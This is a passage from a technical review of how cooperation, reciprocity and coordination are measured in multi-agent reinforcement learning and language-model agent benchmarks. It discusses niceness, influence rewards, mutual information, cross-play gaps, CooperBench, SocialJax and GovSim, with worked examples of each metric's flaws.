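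Because the scores are differences between average payoffs, a reader can check some of them against each other. In a symmetric game, for example, the cooperator's Safety must equal the defector's IncentC, since both compare what a cooperator and a defector each earn when playing a defector. Both values are −18.4 in ordinary Pong, and they differ by 1 point in risky Pong, probably because of the random losses.

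The three properties still guide the design of new methods. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) sets its agent the tasks of sustaining cooperation, resisting exploitation and inducing cooperation in a partner that would otherwise defect. These tasks correspond closely to SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC.

### Niceness

The three scores describe whole strategies. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, wanted agents that could judge their partners' behaviour as it happened and on a graded scale, without needing cooperative and defecting policies trained in advance. They trained two kinds of agent together. An innovator learns only from its own reward, while an imitator also receives a penalty that grows with the difference between its "niceness" and the innovator's.

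Niceness measures how an agent's actions affect the return that another agent can expect. The imitator first learns to predict its own future return from the innovator's situation. This prediction is the state value, V(s). It also learns to predict that return from the innovator's situation together with the action the innovator has just taken, which gives the action value, Q(s, a). The niceness of the action is the difference:

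$$n(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

If an imitator expects a return of 10 and this falls to 8 when the innovator takes one of its coins, the niceness of that action is −2. The niceness of the innovator's conduct up to time t is a sum over its past actions in which older ones count for less:

$$N = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \gamma^{\,t-k}\, n(s_k, a_k)$$

Eccles and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so the stolen coin would still count for about −1.2 after ten steps, but only −0.15 after fifty. A higher γ would make the imitator slower to forgive.

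To check whether the learned predictions made sense, the researchers ran 100 episodes of the Coin Game with trained agents. The average niceness was −0.35 when the innovator took a coin of the imitator's colour, −0.004 when it took one of its own colour and 0.007 when it took none. The network had learned which action was harmful without being told what the coin colours meant. It also gave lower values to moves that brought the innovator nearer to one of the imitator's coins, which a count of stolen coins would not measure.

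Eccles and colleagues also trained imitators to match a hand-written measure for each game, such as the number of wrong coins taken in the Coin Game or waste cells cleaned in Clean-up. In Clean-up, imitators that matched niceness did almost as well as those that matched the hand-written count, and groups with either kind cleaned more and earned more than groups of selfish agents. In Harvest, the hand-written measure led to a larger and more sustainable harvest than niceness did, after less training. In the Coin Game, both kinds of imitator did better than selfish pairs, but neither achieved the nearly perfect cooperation that Lerer and Peysakhovich reported for amTFT. Eccles and colleagues gave no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game.

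These results show that imitators improve outcomes, but not that they reciprocate. To test for reciprocity, the researchers trained a second network on recordings of Clean-up games with one innovator and four imitators. The network predicts each agent's next action, and the researchers used the strength of its internal link from one agent to another to estimate how much the first influences the second. With hand-written imitators, the link from innovator to imitator had a strength of 0.97, compared with 0.30 in the opposite direction and 0.27 between agents in a purely selfish group. With niceness imitators it was only 0.35, compared with 0.21 in the opposite direction. That is still the strongest link in the group, but it isn't far above the figure for selfish agents. A strong link also doesn't show that an imitator responds to good conduct with good conduct, since an agent that merely avoids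 another agent's path is influenced by it too. Mutual information between agents' actions, which is more often used to measure coordination, has the same limitation.

The researchers tested reciprocity better by changing the other agents in an agent's group. They took an innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators, placed several copies of it in one group with no imitators, and let them continue to learn. Cleaning and collective reward soon fell. The innovator had been cleaning because the imitators' responses made it worthwhile, and IncentC measures this kind of effect.

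### What niceness needs, and what it leaves out

To measure niceness, an imitator needs to know the innovator's states and actions and have enough experience to learn two accurate value functions. It does not need labelled actions or the innovator's rewards. The imitator judges its own behaviour with functions learned from the innovator's, so the two agents must have the same actions, observations and payoffs. To meet this condition in the Coin Game, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the coin colours in the innovator's view. The estimates are least reliable for actions the innovator rarely takes, so the researchers penalised imitators for behaving in ways the innovator seldom did. Without this penalty, the results in Clean-up varied more from run to run.

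A more basic problem with using niceness to compare agents is that it measures departures from an agent's own habits, because V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions that the agent usually takes. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma faces an unconditional cooperator, which gets 3 points in a round if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. If the agent cooperates half the time at random, V for that round is 1.5, and a defection has a niceness of −1.5. If the agent cooperates 90% of the time, V is 2.7, and the same defection has a niceness of −2.7. If it always defects, V is 0 and each defection has a niceness of 0. A perfect cooperator also scores 0 in every round. Niceness can therefore show which of an agent's actions help or hurt a partner, but its average over the agent's own behaviour does not measure how cooperative the agent is. Comparing agents would require a common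 baseline policy.

Other methods that avoid labels have the same problem. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of mixed-motive environments, has a built-in reciprocity mechanism based on how far a partner's action departs from that partner's recent baseline. A partner that stayed at the same level of selfishness for long enough would produce no signal.

### Influence on a partner's reward

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) uses a similar idea to train agents called Reciprocators. An action's influence on another agent is that agent's expected return after the action, minus its average expected return over the actions the first agent might have taken, with everyone else's actions held fixed. A Reciprocator keeps a balance for its partner. At each step, it adds the partner's influence on its own return and subtracts its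 own influence on the partner's. It also receives an extra reward equal to the existing balance multiplied by the influence of its latest action on the partner's return.

Suppose the balance is −2 because the partner has done harm, and the Reciprocator now does harm worth −1.5 in return. Its extra reward is (−2) × (−1.5) = 3. If the partner's latest action had no influence, the balance moves to −0.5, so most of the imbalance is gone.

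Zhou and colleagues kept a running measure of influence in both directions, but they did not turn it into a reciprocity score and evaluated their agents mainly by payoffs. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives −1 per round and mutual defection −2, ordinary selfish learners averaged −1.98 with each other. When one of them learned alongside a Reciprocator, it averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03. This is good evidence that the Reciprocator induced cooperation without being exploited. But the tournament included no fixed cooperator or defector, so Safety and IncentC cannot be calculated from it. Because all the agents were learning throughout, the payoffs reflect both how each agent responded within a game and how it shaped the other's learning.

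For the Coin Game, the paper reports the number of coins collected as well as the usual share of own-colour coins. The count mattered because a rival method called MFOS, which learns over many repeated training runs how to influence its opponents, held back a selfish learner by reaching the coins first. The share alone would not have shown how few coins were left for the learner.

When a Reciprocator trained with a selfish learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, its rate of cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues explain that once the learner cooperated predictably, its actions no longer differed from what the Reciprocator expected, so the learner's measured influence fell to zero. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the learner, until the learner's defections restored its influence and cooperation returned. An average over the whole run would hide these cycles. Zhou and colleagues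 leave evaluating reciprocation across several episodes to future work.

### The choice of partners

Scores based on fixed partners depend on how well those partners play. If the trained defector plays badly, every strategy looks safe against it. If the trained cooperator has learned only one way of cooperating, a strategy that cooperates differently may look like a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer relied less on any one agent by training 50 pairs for Fishery and drawing opponents from the whole pool, so that agents met partners they had not trained with. But all the agents in the pool had still learned under the same two reward schemes.

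Averaging over several kinds of partner creates a different problem, because it can hide exploitation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as the running example and rescales them so that mutual defection counts as 0% and mutual cooperation as 100%. In one population, which contained defectors and cooperators whose help the agent had to elicit, the agent earned 2.47 points per round, or about 74%. According to the paper, a score above 100% would mean that the agent was exploiting cooperators. However, an agent can exploit cooperators without scoring above 100%. If half the partners always cooperated and half always defected, an agent that always defected would average 3 points per round and score exactly 100%, while tit-for-tat would score about 50%. Reporting payoffs separately for each kind of partner would show that the defecting agent was exploiting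 the cooperators.

### Retaliation

Reciprocity includes returning harm for harm, and most of these measures give that as much credit as returning help for help. A Reciprocator with a balance of 2 that does its partner a favour worth 1.5 gets a reward of 3, the same as the one that answers harm with harm in the earlier example. IncentC has a similar limitation because it measures only the difference between the partner's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting. A partner might earn 100 points by cooperating with one agent and 50 by defecting on it, but 10 and −40 with a second agent that offers little and punishes severely. IncentC is 50 for both agents. SelfMatch may also miss the second agent's harshness, since two copies that never provoke each other never punish. Reporting the partner's two payoffs alongside their difference would distinguish the two agents.

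### More than two agents

SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC assume a single partner. In a group of five, an agent may face anywhere from zero to four defectors, and a strategy that responds well to one defector may fail against two. It may also be unclear who counts as a cooperator. Peysakhovich and Lerer assume that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other. But Eccles and colleagues point out that Clean-up has many policies that maximise the group's total reward, and in these some agents clean while others eat. An agent that only eats may therefore be cooperating or free-riding, depending on what the others do.

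Eccles and colleagues simplified their five-agent experiments by having all four imitators compare themselves with one innovator. With several innovators, an imitator would have to decide whose conduct to match. In Clean-up, it could not match each one separately, because an agent that stops cleaning to punish one free-rider also reduces the supply of apples for everyone who has been cleaning.

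## How is coordination measured?

In Clean-up, a group can cooperate without coordinating. If all five agents stay at the river to clean it, apples grow but nobody picks them, and the group earns nothing. Each agent has given up a private gain to help the others, which is what cooperation means in a social dilemma. The group fails because the agents' actions don't fit together, and researchers usually call this fit coordination.

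Agents can also coordinate without giving anything up. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor, for example, can pass each other if both keep right or both keep left. Team games don't require players to give anything up either, so a team that does badly lacks skill or coordination rather than goodwill. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for pairs of programming agents, therefore defines coordination as the capability to act and communicate in accordance with others.

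Many mixed-motive games require both coordination and cooperation. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents in Clean-up have to time their cleaning and harvesting well and also let the cleaners eat. In Harvest, they have to spread out over the orchard and refrain from eating too fast. A low collective return in either game doesn't show which was missing.

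### Dependence between agents' actions

If two agents coordinate, one might expect the actions of one to carry information about the actions of the other. Mutual information measures this. If p(x, y) is the probability that one agent does x while the other does y, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each action taken alone, then:

$$I(X; Y) = \sum_{x, y} p(x, y) \log_2 \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

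One measure of coordination is the mutual information between two agents' actions, which is the number of bits by which knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's, on average. It is 0 if the actions are independent. It is 1 if each agent chooses between two equally likely actions and either choice reveals the other.

Jaques and colleagues computed two versions of mutual information for groups of five agents in Clean-up and Harvest, and called both instantaneous coordination. One version is between an agent's action and another agent's next action, $I(a^k_t; a^j_{t+1})$. The other, for agents that can also send each other symbols, is between the symbol an agent sends and another agent's next action, $I(m^k_t; a^j_{t+1})$. The researchers averaged over all steps and then took the highest value for any pair of agents. The score therefore shows whether some pair in the group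 coordinates, but not whether the other three agents do.

They also measured speaker consistency, which is how reliably an agent's symbols match its own actions. An agent that always sends the same symbol when it cleans, and never sends it otherwise, is consistent. If H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value, the score for one agent is:

$$SC = \frac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{c}\left(1 - \frac{H(a \mid m = c)}{H_{\max}}\right) + \operatorname*{mean}_{b}\left(1 - \frac{H(m \mid a = b)}{H_{\max}}\right)\right]$$

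The first half measures how well each symbol c predicts the action, and the second how well each action b predicts the symbol. The version above uses means because the paper's own formula sums the terms, which can't give the range from 0 to 1 that the paper states.

Jaques and colleagues used these measures to study a training method that gives agents an extra reward for influencing what others do, whereas Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocators are rewarded for influencing what others earn. Agents whose symbols earned the extra reward had higher speaker consistency than agents trained without it. Ordinary agents showed almost no instantaneous coordination. The influence-trained agents showed a lot, but only when the researchers restricted the analysis to steps on which influence was at or above its average. Influence exceeded its average on fewer than 10% of steps. This selection weakens the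 result, because the influence reward is itself an estimate of mutual information and steps with high influence are therefore likely to show high mutual information too.

### What mutual information gets wrong

The corridor illustrates what mutual information measures. Suppose two agents meet there many times, and each time they choose sides, either simultaneously or one just after the other. They pass if both keep right or both keep left, and collide otherwise.

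| Pair | Mutual information | Effect on the partner of changing one agent's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switch sides at every meeting, following a shared clock | 1 bit | None | They always pass |
| Both always keep right | 0 bits | None | They always pass |
| One picks a side at random, the other sees this and picks the matching side | 1 bit | The partner switches | They always pass |
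| One picks a side at random, the other sees this and picks the clashing side | 1 bit | The partner switches | They always collide |

The agents with the clock both choose right half the time and both choose left the other half. Independent agents would produce each of these outcomes with a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2, so the mutual information is 2 × 1/2 × log₂(2) = 1 bit. Yet neither agent influences the other, and if one broke the pattern, its partner would continue it. Comparing each action with the partner's next action doesn't expose this lack of influence, because on a fixed schedule each choice also predicts the next one.

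The agents that always keep right coordinate perfectly, but their mutual information is 1 × log₂(1) = 0 because their actions never vary, which leaves no uncertainty to reduce. The measure therefore gives the lowest possible score to stable conventions, which are among the most useful forms of coordination. It also gives the pair that always collides as many bits as the pair in which one agent follows the other correctly, because it measures dependence whether or not the dependence is useful.

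A researcher can remove the effect of the clock by computing the mutual information separately for odd and even meetings, which gives 0 bits in each case. But this requires knowing what both agents are responding to, which in a grid world may be the same apple, patch of waste or third agent.

The alternative is to intervene, as Jaques and colleagues' influence reward does. It compares an agent's action probabilities, given what another agent actually did, with the average over what the other agent might have done in the same situation. Unlike raw mutual information, this gives 0 for the agents with the clock. It also gives 0 for the agents that always keep right, and it doesn't distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The researchers acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another uncooperatively. In a test game where one agent could free another from a box, agents with the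 influence reward opened the box in 88% of episodes, while purely selfish agents never did. The reward rose because the freed agent's behaviour changed, but locking a free agent in a box would presumably change its behaviour just as much.

### Signalling without listening

Measures of communication have similar problems. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does. Speaker consistency measures only signalling. Instantaneous coordination was the only measure in the paper's survey explicitly designed to detect listening.

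Lowe and colleagues tested whether signalling can occur on its own by training pairs of agents on simple games. In each round, the payoffs changed at random, each agent saw both players' payoffs, and the agents exchanged messages before acting simultaneously. Speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action, was well above the value for random messages. In one example pair, one agent's messages clearly indicated its next action.

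The researchers then trained new pairs but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so an agent's messages could not affect its partner. Speaker consistency barely changed. In games with two actions per player it was 0.198 with random messages and 0.202 with real ones, and in games with four actions it was 0.487 with random messages and 0.510 with real ones. The consistency came from the design of the agents' neural networks. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. These layers had learned to separate situations by the action each one called for, so the messages came to reflect the actions as a side effect. When the researchers gave each agent a separate network for messages, speaker consistency in the two-action games fell to 0.028.

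Lowe and colleagues also measured listening directly, by changing the message an agent received and checking whether its action probabilities changed. They call this the causal influence of communication. Changing the message had practically no effect in 89% of the two-action games and almost all of the eight-action games. The reported minimum, which indicates no influence, is the natural logarithm of the number of available messages rather than 0, so the raw averages for the two sets of games can't be compared directly. Messages had less influence in the eight-action games, yet the average there was 2.303, equal to the minimum, compared with 1.408 in the two-action games, where the minimum was 1.386.

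Instantaneous coordination can also err in the opposite direction, failing to detect an agent that always listens. Lowe and colleagues describe a game with random payoffs in which one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other chooses the best reply. The best reply to "I will take action 1" is action 1 in some rounds and action 2 in others, depending on the payoffs. Over many rounds, the listener takes each action half the time whatever the message was, so the mutual information between message and action is 0. Calculating the message's influence within each round and then averaging avoids this error.

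An increase in reward when agents gain a communication channel is good evidence that they use it, and Lowe and colleagues recommend always measuring it. The increase is less useful for comparing two methods, since one may get more reward because its agents act better. Removing the channel from agents that trained with it is also an unreliable test, because a neural network may fail when it loses an input it is used to, even one that carried no information. Lowe and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough. Their causal test covers only the receiver's next action, so it would miss a message that matters ten steps later.

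### Diagnosing how a team works

A researcher can count the events in which agents help or obstruct each other, instead of looking for statistical dependence. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) proposes four dimensions for such counts in team games. Interference and redundancy covers actions that clash or duplicate each other. Coordinated task completion is whether joint work succeeds. Participation and division of labour is how useful work is spread over the team, and coordination efficiency is how much wasted action or delay the team incurs in making progress.

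They tested the scheme in three environments. In STAT, which they built for these tests, agents choose tasks scattered over a grid, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a step. In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food, and some items need several agents to load them together. In Robotic Warehouse, agents carry shelves through shared aisles. The table shows the different counts they used for each dimension in each environment.

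| Dimension | STAT | Level-Based Foraging | Robotic Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference and redundancy | Tasks chosen by several agents at once | Failed or badly timed attempts to load | Blocked movements |
| Coordinated task completion | Tasks completed per step | Food collected | Deliveries |
| Participation and division of labour | Number of different tasks assigned | Evenness of participation, variety of partners | Variation in deliveries between agents |
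| Coordination efficiency | Agents that lose a step to a conflict | Delay before a possible collection happens | Steps per delivery, share of inactive steps |

Counting conflicts and counting idle agents can give different results in the same environment. If three agents choose task A and two choose task B, STAT records two conflicts, and three agents lose a step. If four choose A and one chooses B, it records only one conflict, but three agents still lose a step. The number of conflicts shows how many tasks attracted too many agents, while the number of idle agents shows how many steps the team lost as a result.

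Cardei and colleagues trained up to nine learning methods on nine versions of STAT and compared every pair of methods within each version, which gave 276 comparisons. In 121 of them, the two methods' average returns differed by no more than 1%. Among these 121 pairs, 31 differed at least twofold in conflicts and 38 at least twofold in idle agents. In nine pairs, at least one of the two measures differed fivefold or more. (The comparisons are not all independent, since two of the methods have identical figures on every reported measure in seven of the nine versions.)

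One of the largest gaps appears in the version with five agents and 100 tasks. MAA2C, which gives agents shared information during training, earned an average return of 6,090, and independent Q-learning earned 6,106. Yet the independent learners had about six times as many conflicts per decision (0.101 against 0.016) and lost about nine times as many agent-steps to them (0.154 against 0.017). They also completed slightly more tasks per step. Methods with nearly equal returns can therefore behave differently, but the difference may matter little to the task. An agent that loses a conflict in STAT wastes one step, a small delay on a large map where agents spend most of their time travelling.

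An experiment by Cardei and colleagues supports this reading. When they retrained three methods with a penalty for agents that lost conflicts, the conflict rate fell by 4% to 22%, but task return changed by less than 0.4%. Whether reducing conflicts is worthwhile therefore depends on factors outside the task's reward, such as wear on real robots.

In Level-Based Foraging, with two agents that could see the whole grid, two methods had returns of 0.984 and 0.994, but 53% of one team's loading events failed, compared with 19% of the other's. The team with fewer failures also collected 16% more food per step. The return hardly depended on how quickly the agents finished, so it didn't reflect this difference in speed. A measure of completion time would have shown it without any count of failed loads.

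Results from Robotic Warehouse show why these counts are hard to interpret alone. In a four-agent warehouse, one team had 0.16% of its forward moves blocked and made 0.12 deliveries per episode, while another had 2.3% blocked and made 2.7 deliveries. The agents in the first team rarely got in each other's way because they did very little. Some of the formulas even produce good scores for teams that fail. For example, a team that delivers nothing gets a value of 0 for steps per delivery, where a lower value normally means better performance.

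As with the mutual metric M, an uneven division of labour does not necessarily mean that a group is doing badly. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to value one another's rewards, at least one agent earned nothing in every Clean-up solution they found worth more than 20 points, even though the groups were working together effectively.

Cardei and colleagues describe their dimensions as a common structure for measures that remain specific to each environment, "rather than a universal scalar measure of coordination quality". They acknowledge that deciding which events count as interference in a new environment leaves room for judgement. A blocked movement and a failed load both count as interference, but a rate of 2% for one can't be compared with a rate of 19% for the other. All three environments are team games, so the scheme has not been tested where an agent might obstruct another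 on purpose.

### Familiar and unfamiliar partners

Another approach is to keep the task's own score and compare it with a reference. The self-play score is what agents achieve with copies of themselves or with the partners they trained with. The cross-play score is what they achieve with partners from separate training runs. If J(i, j) is the average team return when an agent from run i plays with an agent from run j, and there are K runs, then:

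$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} J(i, i) - \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(i, j)$$

Suppose a researcher trains ten pairs of agents, each in a separate run, to pass each other in the corridor. Six pairs learn to keep right and four learn to keep left. Every agent passes its own training partner every time, so the self-play score is 100%. Of the 90 ordered combinations of different runs, 30 join two agents that keep right and 12 join two that keep left, so the cross-play score is 42/90, or about 47%. Agents that chose a side at random would pass 50% of the time, so the trained agents do slightly worse than chance with partners from other runs.

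Unlike mutual information, the self-play score gives full credit for a stable convention, and the gap shows that the convention is arbitrary. But the gap does not measure skill. Agents that move at random have a gap of 0 because they do equally badly with everyone, so researchers need to report both scores. The gap also depends on which runs are in the pool. If all ten pairs had happened to learn to keep right, the gap would be 0 even though the agents would still collide with anyone who had learned to keep left.

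In mixed-motive games, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores can have nothing to do with coordination. In the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a tit-for-tat agent and a constant defector average 200 points when each plays a copy of itself, but only 101.5 when they play each other. The gap is 98.5 points per agent, but neither agent has misread the other's convention. Tests that place agents among unfamiliar co-players, either as the resident majority or as a visiting minority, extend cross-play to larger groups, and their results are ambiguous in the same way.

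### Two agents against one

CooperBench compares a pair of language-model agents with a single agent given the same workload. Each of its 652 tasks consists of two features to add to an open-source program. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to the same parts of the code. In the "Coop" condition, each agent receives one feature and works on its own copy of the program. The agents can send each other messages but can't see each other's code. The benchmark then merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. In the "Solo" condition, one agent implements both features.

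Comparing how agents perform alone and in pairs helps to separate coordination from programming skill. A drop from 50% to 30% and a drop from 80% to 60% are both 20 points, but the first is 40% of solo performance and the second is 25%. Khatua and colleagues therefore report retention, the share of solo performance that agents keep when they work in pairs. They calculate it from success rates across ten levels of difficulty, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the raw counts.

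| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 0.60 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 0.68 |

Every model did worse in pairs than alone. Across all five, retention was 0.59, a loss of 41%. The paper also gives the loss as 30% in its abstract and as around 50% for the leading models, so it helps to specify which figure is being quoted. All five models date from 2025, so the results don't show how well newer models coordinate.

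Qwen3-30B, the weakest model at coding, has the highest retention. Khatua and colleagues suggest a floor effect, since a model that solves only 41 tasks when working alone has little performance to lose. Like the gap between self-play and cross-play, retention therefore can't rank models by itself.

The solo agent also has the advantage of seeing all the code it is changing, so the loss reflects both the agents' failure to coordinate and the difficulty of working on separate copies. The same models might show a different loss in a different set-up. In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brought another feature that had to work, success would probably fall even without any coordination problem. If each feature independently succeeded 83% of the time, for example, the figures would be about 69%,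 57% and 47%, which is a smaller fall than the one observed.

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without messages, and the average success rate hardly changed (17.6% without messages, 17.1% with them). The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which did reduce conflicts between the two sets of changes. In one task, both agents had to add an option to the same function. They exchanged ten messages, mostly about which lines each would edit, but one reported the wrong default value for an option and the other never noticed. Communication would have appeared to help if the measure had been the number of conflicting edits rather than tests of the finished program.

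## Why do environments and methods keep bringing their own metrics?

A paper's conclusions can depend on what it counts, as the CooperBench experiment on messages shows. Du and colleagues found that most papers on mixed-motive games introduce measures that fit only their own task or method.

### The counts and the concepts behind them

The table lists common examples from that literature. The third column gives the concept each count most plausibly stands for, and the last gives another possible cause of a high count.

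| Metric | Environment or mechanism | Concept | Another source of high counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste cleaned | Clean-up | Contribution to a public good | A longer episode, in which more waste appears |
| Apples left standing | Harvest | Restraint | Agents that never learned to harvest |
| Own-colour coins collected | Coin Game | Respect for the other player's interests | Fast agents that take every coin they can reach |
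| Gifts sent | Methods that let agents give away reward | Sharing | Two agents passing the same reward back and forth |
| Zaps | Games with a beam that fines or removes agents | Sanctioning | Attacks on rivals in order to eat their apples |
| Turn-taking | Clean-up | Division of resources over time | Agents that take turns exploiting each other |
| Territoriality | Clean-up | Division of resources in space | One agent driving the others from the best area |

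Some of these concepts are measured in more than one way. Another paper in the review used the distance between agents to measure how well they divided up the map, and a paper on a method related to gifting counted the incentives that agents gave one another. Conversely, the same event can count for cooperation in one paper and against it in another. One paper in the review trained agents to punish whatever their group punishes and tracked the likelihood of a zap to see whether a norm was forming, whereas Perolat and colleagues' measure of peace falls with every successful zap.

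Two papers that use the same count in a game of the same name may have incomparable results. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Clean-up, five agents start beside a river that is already full of waste, and cleaning carries no penalty. In *SocialJax*, seven agents start beside a clean river, and no waste appears for 50 steps. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam, so the same amount of cleaning is a larger sacrifice.

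Cleaning may not even be a sacrifice. In the *OpenSocialJax* (2026) version of Clean-up, a lone cleaner among free-riders earns more than it would if nobody cleaned, so a selfish agent has a reason to clean when the others won't. In the *SocialJax* version, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate, so a lone cleaner gains nothing by cleaning.

The versions of Harvest also differ in how fast apples regrow. When an empty spot has one apple nearby, an apple regrows there with a probability of 0.005 per step in Hughes and colleagues' version and 0.001 in *SocialJax*. Groups that leave the same number of apples standing in the two versions have therefore not shown the same restraint.

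### Seven metrics for nine environments

Little had changed by 2025. *SocialJax* contains nine environments, three of them versions of Harvest, and defines a separate metric for each, although three of its authors, Du, Leibo and Willis, had also written the 2023 review that called for general metrics.

| Environment | Metric | What the counted event does |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Own-colour coins collected | Gives the collector 1 point and harms nobody |
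| Commons Harvest (three versions) | Apples remaining on the map | Gives no reward, but keeps the orchard growing |
| Clean Up | Polluted tiles cleaned | Gives the cleaner no reward, but helps apples grow |
| Coop Mining | Gold mined | Gives 8 points to each of the two to four miners |
| Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms eaten | Gives the eater nothing and shares 3 points among the others |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens received as gifts | Costs the giver a token and gives the receiver three |
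| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Cooperative resources collected | Gives no reward until two agents meet and compare what they hold |

Gold mined is mainly evidence of coordination, because miners who share gold all profit from it. Blue mushrooms eaten are evidence of willingness to accept a disadvantage for others, because an agent that eats one gains nothing and can't move for 20 steps. Yet the paper treats a higher value of the metric as a sign of more cooperative behaviour in every environment.

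Some of the counts are also misleading even in the game they were made for. In Coins, pairs trained on their own rewards collected 101 coins of their own colour, while pairs trained on a common reward collected 164. These counts understate the difference in returns, which were 39 and 164. Each coin of the wrong colour lowers the pair's total by 1 point, so the selfish pairs must have taken about 62 of them. The share of own-colour coins, which Foerster and colleagues reported, would have been about 62% for the selfish pairs and close to 100% for the common-reward pairs.

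The count of apples left on the map in Harvest has a different problem, which *SocialJax* acknowledges. Agents can score high by eating too little, and even a group that ate nothing would score high. In the open version, agents trained to value only the others' rewards left 38 apples, and agents trained on a common reward left 24. But the first group earned 255 and the second 420, because the first group held back from apples it could have eaten safely.

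In the Prisoner's Dilemma arena, the metric, which counts the cooperative resources collected, ranks a more successful group below selfish agents. Agents that exchanged part of their rewards collected 50 cooperative resources and earned 260, while selfish agents collected 59 and earned 144. The payoff from a meeting depends on the proportion of cooperative resources that each agent holds. If two agents hold only cooperative resources, one with a single resource and the other with ten, they play equally cooperatively, but the metric gives the second a higher score.

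*SocialJax* was mainly meant to speed up training, not to provide the common metrics the review had asked for. Still, it is telling that researchers who knew the problem well found it natural to add tailored counts.

### Rebuilding the same concepts for language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) starts from general measures, but its figures still can't be compared with the originals. It introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing scenario, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses permanently. Two other scenarios, about grazing and river pollution, use the same mathematics.

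Piatti and colleagues followed Perolat and colleagues in reporting several measures. Survival time is the number of months for which the stock stays above 5 tons. Efficiency compares the total catch with what the group could have taken by catching 50 tons a month, the most that a full lake can replace:

$$u = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{total catch}}{12 \times 50}\right)$$

The "(in)equality" metric is the same as E, so higher values mean more equality. Over-usage is the share of catches that exceed a sustainable threshold.

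The table shows two of these measures, along with Perolat and colleagues' S and U, for four imaginary groups. In all four, the five agents always split the catch evenly, and one month counts as one step.

| What the group catches | Survival time | Efficiency | S | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tons in month 1 | 1 | 17% | 1 | 8.3 |
| 50 tons every month | 12 | 100% | 6.5 | 50 |
| 5 tons every month | 12 | 10% | 6.5 | 5 |
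| Nothing until month 12, then all 100 tons | 12 | 17% | 12 | 8.3 |

Survival time and S are both meant to measure sustainability, but survival time depends on how much of the resource is left, while S depends on when the agents are rewarded. The group that waits until month 12 has a much higher S than the groups that fish every month, but the same survival time.

Efficiency and U both rise with the total catch, but U has no built-in upper limit. Converting Harvest's U into a percentage would require knowing the largest harvest the orchard could sustain. This maximum is easy to calculate for GovSim's lake but much harder for the orchard, where regrowth depends on where the remaining apples are.

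Over-usage has no counterpart among the original four measures, and its formula is ambiguous. On one reading, it compares each agent's catch with the amount the whole group can sustainably take, which is 50 tons from a full lake. If five agents take 20 tons each, they empty the lake, but over-usage is 0% because no agent exceeds 50 tons. If the threshold is instead each agent's equal share of 10 tons, over-usage is 100%.

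GovSim left only the equality formula unchanged, and its results show the formula's familiar weakness, that a group can score high even when it destroys the resource. GPT-4o, the best model tested, sustained the resource for 9.3 months on average and had an equality of 94%. Groups of GPT-3.5 agents usually destroyed it in the first month but still scored 91%.

### Suites that share more

Several newer benchmarks use a common structure across games. *M3-BENCH* defines a set of indicators that many of its tasks share, such as the cooperation rate and reciprocation. One of them measures how much welfare a group has lost:

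$$\Delta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W^{\star} - W}{W^{\star} - W^{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $W$ is the group's total payoff per round, $W^{\star}$ is the highest total the game allows, and $W^{\text{ref}}$ is a baseline chosen for the task. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, with mutual defection as the baseline, a pair that takes turns defecting loses (6 − 5)/(6 − 2) = 25% of the possible gain. Unlike a count of waste or coins, this figure has a similar meaning in any game with a known best result and a suitable baseline.

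When an indicator doesn't apply to a task, *M3-BENCH* leaves it out and increases the weights of the rest. For example, if three indicators have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the second doesn't apply, the other two weights become about 0.71 and 0.29. Two games can therefore have scores on the same scale that are based on different mixtures of indicators.

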